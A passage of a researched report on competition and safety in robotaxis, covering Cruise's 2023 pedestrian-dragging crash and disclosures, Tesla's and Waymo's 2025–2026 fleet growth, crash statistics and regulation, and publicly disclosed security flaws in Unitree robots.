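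The August vote does little to explain what happened in October. The vote concerned when and where the companies could charge for rides, and Cruise had already been running driverless cars across the city at all hours without paying customers. Its fleet was also smaller in October than on the day of the vote.

### Twenty feet

On the evening of October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reported that she suffered severe injuries.

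Cruise described its car's first impact with the woman as unavoidable. The dragging was a separate failure, which happened because the software pulled the car over as it would after a minor scrape. Pulling over then makes sense because a stopped car blocks traffic, but a car should not move if someone may be underneath it. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

### What Cruise told the regulators

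Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what regulators had learned and when. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its findings are in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

By the time Cruise met officials on October 3, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise then told those officials that the car had moved again or dragged the woman.

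Other agencies learned more. The city's police, fire and transport departments saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, received a copy within hours of its meeting with Cruise. Cruise employees say the CPUC declined an offer to watch the video. Journalists saw only a version that stopped before the Cruise car reached the woman.

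The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a shortened video and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. A forensic search did not show which version Cruise had played. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, and the CPUC suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Two days later, Cruise stopped running driverless cars in every other city.

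Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. They made sure everyone heard about the Nissan's role but left out what their own car had done next. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* notes that the firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". However, the firm did not find that anyone had set out to mislead regulators.

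That last finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and the companies it was investigating were also its clients. In November 2024, Cruise went further than the firm had, admitting to avoid prosecution that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, also points out that Quinn Emanuel described Cruise's internal discussions at length, but none of GM's and almost none of Cruise's dealings with GM. The missing records are the most likely to show whether GM, Cruise's owner, was pressing it to expand. Quinn Emanuel did not investigate the cars' safety either, so its report cannot be expected to show whether competition led Cruise to launch too early.

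### The fines and GM's withdrawal

Cruise paid three penalties in 2024:

- $112,500 to settle the CPUC's complaint that it had withheld information.
- $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports.
- $500,000 as a criminal fine under its agreement with federal prosecutors.

The penalties total about $2.1 million, less than Cruise was losing every day. Losing its operating permits cost the company far more. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff the following month.

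Cruise returned to a few cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. On December 10, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. GM's reasons for leaving the business are not evidence of why Cruise's car had dragged a woman 14 months earlier.

### How strong the link to rivalry is

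The most direct evidence about Cruise comes from anonymous insiders who, The New York Times reported in November 2023, blamed a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. According to the newspaper, Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo much as Uber had dominated Lyft. This supports the view that rivalry encouraged Cruise to expand quickly, but it doesn't connect rivalry to the code that made the car pull over.

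The table grades the main decisions separately, because a single verdict on either company would hide how much the evidence differs.

| Decision or failure | Evidence that rivalry contributed | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Uber used one safety driver instead of two | Uber documented its wish for more test cars, and employees testified to pressure to catch up | Saving on staff |
| Uber suppressed hard braking | Inferred from the timing of two emails | Too many false alarms |
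| Uber switched off Volvo's braking | None beyond the general hurry | Radar interference |
| Cruise expanded quickly | Claimed by insiders in the press | Revenue targets |
| Cruise's car pulled over after the impact | Inferred from timing alone | Weak engineering |
| Cruise left out the dragging | Inferred, since internal records show concern about news coverage | Hostility to regulators |

The effect of revenue targets is difficult to separate from that of rivalry. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, and it later set a target of $1 billion for 2025. A company without rivals could set the same targets and hurry to meet them. But investors may have believed such figures because they expected whichever company grew large first to keep the market. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what GM's directors said about Waymo when they approved Cruise's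 plans.

The hostility to regulators is better documented. Quinn Emanuel found an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise, along with poor leadership and coordination. This is probably the best explanation for the silence on October 3. Rivalry may have contributed, since bad publicity does more harm when riders can switch to another robotaxi, but the published findings don't show anyone at Cruise making that argument.

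Waymo competed with Uber in 2018 and with Cruise in 2023, under much the same rules, and had no comparable disaster in either period, so rivalry alone cannot explain the crashes. But the comparison is rough. Waymo led for most of this time and had a rich parent company, so rivalry may still have contributed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a comfortable gap can take more safety precautions than the others. Cruise's own history is also mixed, since in 2019 it postponed its planned robotaxi launch to do more testing, even though Waymo was already ahead.

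### What the crashes did to the other operators

After the Tempe crash, Toyota and Nvidia temporarily stopped testing on public roads, but Waymo and GM did not. Within days, Waymo's chief executive used his rival's accident to advertise Waymo's technology, saying the company's cars could have handled the situation.

Regulators' responses varied by state. Arizona suspended only Uber, and the NTSB complained in late 2019 that any other developer could still test there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance in July 2018, and officials said the crash had significantly influenced it. Developers testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front of the car or give a single driver extra training. By the time the NTSB finished its report, all six developers testing in Pennsylvania were using two people. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six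 had applied for it because it served as a stamp of approval.

Uber changed the most after the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It had also created a safety department, and a new camera system alerted supervisors when a driver looked away for several seconds. These precautions made testing slower and more expensive while its competitors kept driving. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The pandemic, which had cut deeply into Uber's main business, was another reason to sell.

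The public became more wary of every company's cars for a while. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018. Some of that increase may be due to a fatal crash five days after Tempe that involved a Tesla's driver-assistance system.

The same surveys show no such rise after the Cruise crash. The share was 68% at the start of 2023 and 66% a year later. These are national figures, and feeling in San Francisco may have been different. In February 2024 a crowd there set fire to an empty Waymo car, although nobody has shown that Cruise's crash was the reason. That month the CPUC also suspended Waymo's request to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco, but it approved the request on March 1.

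Waymo then opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, and its paid rides across all its cities rose from about 50,000 a week in May to 150,000 in October. Cruise's absence must have helped, at least in San Francisco, where Waymo had lost its only direct competitor. It is unclear how much, because Waymo was also growing in Phoenix and Los Angeles and had been preparing its expansion for years.

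Other operators do not publish how their cars behave after hitting someone, so it is hard to know whether they changed their software because of Cruise. But they could see that California had punished Cruise and let its rival expand. In the version of *Racing to the Precipice* adapted to fleets, a follower that expects regulators to act this way has less reason to cut safety to overtake the leader.

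## Tesla and Waymo, 2025 to 2026

Cruise's exit left Waymo without a close rival in the United States, and Tesla has been trying to become one. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about seven years after Waymo opened its first commercial service in Phoenix. By November 2026, Tesla had more robotaxis registered in Texas than Waymo. In those 17 months, Tesla removed employees from many of its cars and launched a vehicle with no steering wheel. Waymo, meanwhile, opened freeway rides to the public, and California ordered its cars off the freeways after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones.

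### The size of the two fleets

Waymo is still much larger than Tesla nationally. Understanding Robots, a site that covers the industry, estimated that Waymo had around 4,000 vehicles in early October 2026 and had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to a company statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

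Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) lists San Antonio, which Tesla opened on November 10, as the company's eighth city. In its first safety report, Tesla claims 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October, about as many as Waymo's cars cover in a week. A post on DSHR's Blog (2026) puts Tesla's total in August at only 380,000, so most of those miles are recent.

The best public count of both fleets comes from Texas, where companies have had to register their robotaxis since May 28, 2026. On the first day, Tesla had 42 vehicles and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The table shows how the registered fleets grew. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, and the Model Y is an ordinary Tesla SUV.

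| Date in 2026 | Tesla Model Y | Tesla Cybercab | Tesla total | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 577 |
| October 9 | 420 | 319 | 739 | – |
| November 11 | 729 | 573 | 1,302 | 1,297 |
| November 17 | 734 | 773 | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| November 25 | 734 | 822 | 1,556 | – |

The evidence supports the report that Tesla passed Waymo. Tesla Mag read the whole registry shortly after 1 a.m. Texas time on November 11 and archived the serial numbers. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) gives the same two totals for November 10. Both sites cater to Tesla enthusiasts, but the later figures are also consistent with each other. According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), Waymo had regained the lead by 15 vehicles before Tesla added 201 on November 17. Subtracting those 201 from Tesla's new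 total leaves 1,306, 15 fewer than Waymo's 1,321.

However, a registered vehicle may not be carrying anyone. The registry lists the vehicles each company may run without a driver in Texas, but not where they operate, how many rides they give or whether an employee is inside. Companies can also register cars well before they need them. On November 17 the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, but a video showed more than 50 parked in rows in Dallas.

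Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Tesla had 1,107 registered Cybercabs by late November, of which riders had logged 518. The number in use may be higher than 518, since riders log only the cars they notice. Waymo's total has the same limits, and only about a third of its fleet is in Texas. The registry therefore shows that Tesla is preparing to run many more cars, but not that it carries more passengers than Waymo, even in Texas.

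### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla started in Austin with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Each car had a safety monitor in the passenger seat who could stop the car but not steer it, which made the monitor a weaker safeguard than a safety driver.

The launch came later than Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted. He had said that Tesla's cars would drive themselves across the country by 2018, and later that a million robotaxis would be on the road by mid-2020, according to Jacobs in *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*. At the end of 2025, Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in Austin, and Waymo had about 200.

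Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on January 22, 2026, using a single car. Armenio (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi* that by late May about 30 of Tesla's 42 registered cars ran with no employee inside. This slow start limited how much harm the cars could do if Tesla had misjudged their safety.

The evidence behind the decision looks limited, at least from outside. Fortune (2026) estimates that the fleet had covered a little over 800,000 miles by mid-January. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its driverless permit there. Tesla could also learn from customers' cars, which run related software under a driver's supervision, but a car that does well with a person ready to intervene may do worse without one.

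To judge the risk of removing its monitors, Tesla would have needed to know how often they had prevented a crash. If they had acted once a week, for example, removing them added a lot of risk. Tesla presumably has this number, but Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, pointed out in late 2025 that outsiders had no data on it.

In a May 2026 Reuters investigation that Armenio summarizes, former Tesla employees said the company's software still had trouble with emergency vehicles and school buses. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with both.

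Tesla expanded much faster from the summer onwards. In October it moved its closing time in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and Musk explained that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. By November 25 Tesla was running around the clock in all eight cities, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Tesla may have solved the problem by then, but a few weeks is little time to test for such a rare hazard.

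### What Tesla's crash reports leave out

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and each report has space for a description of what happened. Tesla has redacted all of its descriptions as confidential business information, while Waymo, Zoox and two other developers describe their crashes in detail, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The public versions of Waymo's filings also leave out some details, including the locations of its Los Angeles crashes.

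Tesla also reported a crash in July 2025 without mentioning any injury. Five months later it amended the report to say the crash had caused minor injuries and a hospitalization. Tesla may have learned of the injuries late, or the first report may have been careless. Outsiders cannot tell which because the description is redacted.

Tesla may have real secrets to protect in these descriptions, but its rivals face the same risk and publish anyway.

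By November 2026, NHTSA's automated driving data included 43 crash reports about Tesla's robotaxis, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found that the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and that none of the crashes happened on a highway. Four involved Cybercabs in Austin, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In one, a Cybercab carrying a passenger crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb.

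Four more Cybercab crashes are in a separate file on driver assistance because those cars had steering wheels and human test drivers. One car was traveling at 53 mph in Philadelphia, and two of the other crashes caused minor injuries.

In its safety report, Tesla claims no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. That total excludes test cars and all miles driven with a monitor, so it leaves out the 2025 hospitalization. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about 2.4 police-reported injuries over the same distance, so even a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 9% chance of causing none. Tesla's record is mildly encouraging, but it comes from slow streets and can't show how the cars would do on faster roads.

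### The Cybercab and Zoox's exemption

Under US self-certification, a manufacturer declares that a new car meets the federal safety standards and can sell it without prior approval, though NHTSA can check it afterwards. Many of those standards assume a human driver. One requires a foot-operated brake, but the Cybercab has no pedals.

Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on September 3, 2026, after telling NHTSA that the car complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although Texas had only 45 Cybercabs registered at the time. The agency wants to see the process and technical data behind the certification, especially how much it depended on Tesla's decision that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

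NHTSA sent Tesla 21 follow-up questions about physical tests, simulations and engineering analysis, according to Playtech's *Tesla vrea să țină secrete explicațiile despre siguranța Cybercab*. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified some cars with temporary controls and then removed the controls. Tesla wanted until November to reply, but NHTSA granted a shorter extension, and Tesla answered by October 30. Tesla asked the agency to keep the key technical material confidential.

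The audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and it does not examine how well the Cybercab drives. Whether the car meets the brake standard, or any of the other standards, does not show whether it drives carefully.

Zoox had the same problem with its own vehicle, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. It had carried passengers in Las Vegas since 2025 but needed an exemption before it could charge them. NHTSA granted one in August 2026, the first of its kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. Zoox gave up months of fares while it waited for the regulator's decision, whereas Tesla started charging without one.

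Zoox has also expanded more gradually. When it began service in Santa Monica in November, it carried only employees and their friends and families, and a public waiting list was to follow in 2027. Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* quotes the city manager's praise for its "measured, collaborative approach". But Zoox had only about 100 of its vehicles nationwide in early autumn, while Tesla registered ten times as many Cybercabs in Texas within three months of launch. Waiting for the exemption can't explain the whole gap, since Tesla already mass-produced cars.

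### Waymo goes onto the freeway and comes off again

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and in Miami in May 2026. Using freeways makes a robotaxi far more useful for trips to an airport or across a large city, but it also makes some mistakes more dangerous, especially near road workers.

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs, with police in the distance. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*. The recall report said the cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. Waymo resumed freeway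 rides in the summer and added Austin in September.

The same kind of failure happened again within months. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video of the encounter in which an officer swerves in front of the car to hold it back.

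On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the order on November 17. The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a person behind the wheel, and its service on ordinary streets continues. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

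Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 19 it filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision and concerned police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

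Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that those on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. More worrying, the earlier corrections had not worked. Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for passing stopped buses, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the new software was in place.

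Repairs like these are hard to verify, because a car may drive for weeks before it encounters the arrangement of cones, signs and lights that the previous version mishandled. Waymo could have kept its cars off freeways for longer while it ran more human-supervised tests in construction zones. It isn't clear how much longer Waymo would have needed, or whether it considered competitors when it chose its return date.

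### What the crash rates can show

Several widely quoted comparisons put Tesla's crash rate far above that of human drivers. The best-known one, by Electrek, divides about 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes Tesla had reported by February 2026, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported this as almost four times Tesla's own estimate of the human rate. Tesla's rate looks almost nine times as high as the human rate if the human rate includes only police-reported crashes, which EVXL puts at one every 500,000 miles.

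The calculation compares different kinds of crashes, because Tesla must report minor bumps that a human driver would not report to the police. Of its five crashes in December 2025 and January 2026, two happened while the car was reversing at 1 or 2 mph, and a third was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. The crash that sounds most serious was a collision with a fixed object at 17 mph.

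IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) shows how to correct for this. The researchers collected crash reports from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police.

If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes also qualified, that would be about three, or one every 265,000 miles, which is close to the study's implied human rate of one every 250,000 miles. But three crashes are far too few for a reliable rate, and the true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in 2025. Nobody outside Tesla can sort the crashes properly while the descriptions are redacted. Tesla also had a monitor in the car for all of these miles.

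Comparing Tesla directly with Waymo raises further problems:

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports per million miles, Electrek, late 2025 | 16 | 10 | Waymo's reports include years with a stricter reporting rule |
| Crash reports per million miles, more recent figures | 17.5, to January 2026 | Under 6, in 2026 | Tesla's cars had monitors, and the two fleets drove on different roads |
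| Police-reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS | Cannot be calculated | 1.3, against 4.0 for human drivers | The data end in 2024 |

The figure of under six comes from the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), which puts Waymo's 2023 rate at about 57. The change in reporting rules must account for some of that drop. The second row is the fairest of the raw comparisons, and it favors Waymo by about three to one. But it doesn't distinguish the effect of bad driving from that of the tight parking lots where many of Tesla's low-speed crashes may have happened.

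An updated Tesla rate can't be calculated from these figures either, because the 43 reports cover cars with and without monitors, while the 3.11 million miles cover only cars without them.

Waymo's record is much better established. The IIHS study counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% lower. The study is an independent check on Waymo's own claim of an 82% reduction, although it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. Crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

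Waymo also claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles. IIHS gives no matching figure. The newspaper also reports that Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where the company calculated that human drivers would have had 11. Even if human drivers would have had only half that many, Waymo's record would be very unlikely to be luck. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes in which they did not appear to be at fault, but the company's record is still too short to compare death rates.

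These results give regulators little evidence about freeway driving, because the study ends almost a year before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as a car driving through a closed lane and narrowly missing workers. The DMV could therefore have a good reason to act even if Waymo's crash record is excellent.

### Whether the follower took more risk

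Tesla took more risk than Waymo in that it acted on less evidence. It removed its monitors after far fewer robotaxi miles than Waymo had driven before comparable steps, and it launched the Cybercab while the law was unsettled. But it began with one unmonitored car, kept its driverless service off highways and limited its hours for most of the year.

Waymo had better evidence of safety than Tesla but exposed many more people to risk. It drove roughly 70 million driverless miles between February and July 2026. At a fifth of the national injury rate for human drivers, its cars would have caused about ten injuries over that distance. At the full human rate, Tesla's cars would have caused two or three over their 3.11 million miles. These hypothetical figures show how a more careful operator can do more total harm than a less careful one because it drives more. It can also prevent more harm, if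 its riders would otherwise have traveled with human drivers.

Waymo's return to freeways is the clearest case of a leader taking a risk it could have postponed. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* also mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively. The change may have been a concession to impatient riders, or a sensible fix for cars so hesitant that they confused other drivers.

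The laboratory race gave weak evidence that followers take more risks, and this contest adds little to it. A comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of trailing from their other differences. Zoox also trails Waymo, but it waited for its exemption.

Little in Tesla's public statements connects the decisions to a rival. Musk has said that Waymo "never really had a chance", and Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company wanted to "swarm Austin with Cybercabs everywhere", as Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys* reports. Musk was boasting about the outcome, and Tesla could want to fill Austin with Cybercabs even without a competitor. Neither man gave Waymo's lead as a reason for removing monitors or for certifying the Cybercab without an exemption.

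Musk had other reasons to hurry. Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, which depends partly on putting a million robotaxis into commercial service. Tesla's car sales had slowed, and investors were valuing the company largely on its promises about autonomy. Musk had been making such promises since 2016, before Waymo had a commercial service. Competition with Waymo may have added to the pressure, because investors could see its cars in Austin, but measuring its effect would require internal records like those that emerged about Uber.

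The clearest case of a company responding to a rival is political. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reports that Uber wants to keep Waymo from getting too far ahead and is pushing for laws that require networks to combine robotaxis with human drivers. This case doesn't involve any company taking shortcuts in testing.

### What the rules reward

The federal government sets standards for vehicles, while states decide who may operate them. Tesla launched in 2025 under a Texas law that placed few requirements on operators. According to the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*, a driverless car had to obey federal and traffic law, carry a recording device, and be registered and insured. Tesla could decide when to remove a safety monitor.

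Since May 28, 2026, commercial operators in Texas have also needed authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. One condition is that the car must be able to reach a safe state if its driving system fails, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). The public can look up authorized companies and file safety complaints. Police are still responsible for enforcing traffic law, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

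California requires a separate permit for each stage, from testing with a safety driver to testing without one to serving the public. The differences affect what an operator gains by moving early.

| Rule | Before launch | After launch | Reward for moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California permits | The operator needs a permit for each stage | The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit | Goes to whoever completes the stages first |
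| Texas authorization | The operator must meet the state's conditions | The state enforces the authorization and police enforce traffic law | Goes to whoever is ready to launch first |
| Federal self-certification | The manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies | NHTSA can audit the claim and seek a recall | Lasts at least until NHTSA reaches a decision |
| Federal exemption | The manufacturer applies and waits | NHTSA's conditions apply | Small, unless rivals must wait too |

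The best available comparison is between Tesla's operations in Texas and California. Tesla competes with Waymo in both Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It removed its monitors in Austin in January 2026. In California, where it had logged only 562 autonomous test miles since 2016, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver in October because regulators required one. The rivalry was much the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference. California's permit requirements can account for it, although Tesla may also have preferred to start near its Texas headquarters.

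California's permit system also protects the leader to some extent, since a follower with cheaper cars still has to work through the same stages that Waymo did. But the leader can lose part of its advantage, as the freeway order shows. The DMV prohibited only the activity it considered dangerous and left Waymo's street service alone, whereas in 2023 it had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits. A narrow restriction lets a regulator act early without destroying the business. Waymo's rivals also had little to gain from the order, since neither Tesla nor Zoox had a citywide driverless service in California that could take over the freeway trips.

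Federal self-certification gives the biggest advantage to an operator willing to accept legal risk. Tesla increased its registered Cybercabs in Texas from 45 to 1,107 between its launch on September 3 and the end of November, while the audit continued. Zoox spent the equivalent period waiting. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, so a legally doubtful design may soon be clearly legal. If that happens, Tesla will have gained months on a more cautious company.

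If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab doesn't comply, Tesla may have to change or withdraw a large fleet. That would include any cars it has sold to private owners, who were due to receive their first Cybercabs in December. This risk discourages an early launch only if Tesla expects a decision before it has earned back the cost.

Future rules could make launching early even more valuable. A bill before the city council in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and charge operators 15 cents per mile. If the city allotted places under the cap first come, first served, the first fleet to qualify could shut out a safer rival that took longer to test its cars.

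## Security flaws in Unitree robots

Someone who broke into an operator's software could stop its machines without the kind of legal order California needed to take Waymo's cars off its freeways. They could perhaps also steer the machines or watch through their cameras. Much of the public evidence on whether an outsider could do this to a whole fleet concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells legged and humanoid robots to researchers, police forces and other buyers around the world.

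### A hidden service and a Bluetooth flaw

In March 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog started an undocumented remote-access service every time it booted. According to AHA!'s formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), anyone with a valid key to the service could control the robot completely and use it to reach other devices on its owner's network. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions of the Go1, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, came with the service.

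Makris and Finisterre published a second flaw, called UniPwn, on September 20, 2025. It affected newer models, namely the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots use Bluetooth during Wi-Fi setup, and Unitree had protected that exchange with the same keys on every robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot's computer, then copy its data or stop its owner from installing later updates. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time, and Makris said they had ignored his attempts to warn them.

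A hijacked robot could also hurt someone. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 meters per second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to cause a severe injury in a collision.

### From one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them without anyone's help. Whether an outbreak would grow depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one encounters. If an infected robot comes within range of ten others before someone cleans it, and one in twenty robots is still vulnerable, it infects an average of 0.5 robots and the outbreak dies out. In a depot full of unpatched robots, it could infect all ten. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that real-world spread also depends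 on settings, patches and operators' habits.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, disclosed two ways of taking over the G1 EDU, the educational version of the humanoid, one of which began over Bluetooth. He used two robots in one room to test whether an infection could spread between them, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). His is the most specific published test of this kind, but two robots can show only that spread is possible, not how fast an infection would move through a working fleet or whether anyone would notice it.

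Laflamme's Bluetooth attack also relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. The service gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot.

### How Unitree responded

Makris and Finisterre first reported their suspicions about the Go1 in December 2023, in a message on Twitter. Unitree disabled the known key in March 2025, two days after the two published their findings. The service remained on the robots, so a new key would expose them again unless their owners removed the service.

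The researchers contacted Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they disclosed UniPwn publicly, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Unitree responded better in 2026. Spider's Web's *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (2026) reports that the company's security team reproduced and confirmed two flaws that Laflamme and a colleague had found in the Go2. The company also paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards for his work on the G1, and he praised the team's speed, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

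| Disclosure | Models | What an intruder needed | Unitree's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Go1 | A key to the remote-access service | Disabled the known key |
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Bluetooth range | Said it had completed most fixes |
| 2026 | Go2 | A connection to the robot | Update 1.1.13, which may have left one flaw in the educational version |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | For the Bluetooth attack, proximity and a Unitree account | Ownership check in July, new firmware on September 1 |

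Laflamme hasn't checked the September firmware himself. The ownership check blocks the attack he demonstrated, and it protected every robot at once because Unitree made the change on its own servers.

### What the robots report

Makris and Finisterre also worked with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, to study the data that the G1 sends to outside servers. For *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), they recorded ten minutes of one robot's traffic. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes to servers that the researchers link to China. The report covered the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the functions that were switched on, and the computer's load.

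Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than their evidence. Sound and video travel over the robot's internal network, where someone connected to the same local network could intercept them, but the researchers could not confirm that the robot sent either to the outside servers. They also report a data rate of about 1 megabit per second for the main connection, but 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes averages only about 120 bits per second. The higher rate may have been a brief peak, or they may not have decoded most of the traffic.

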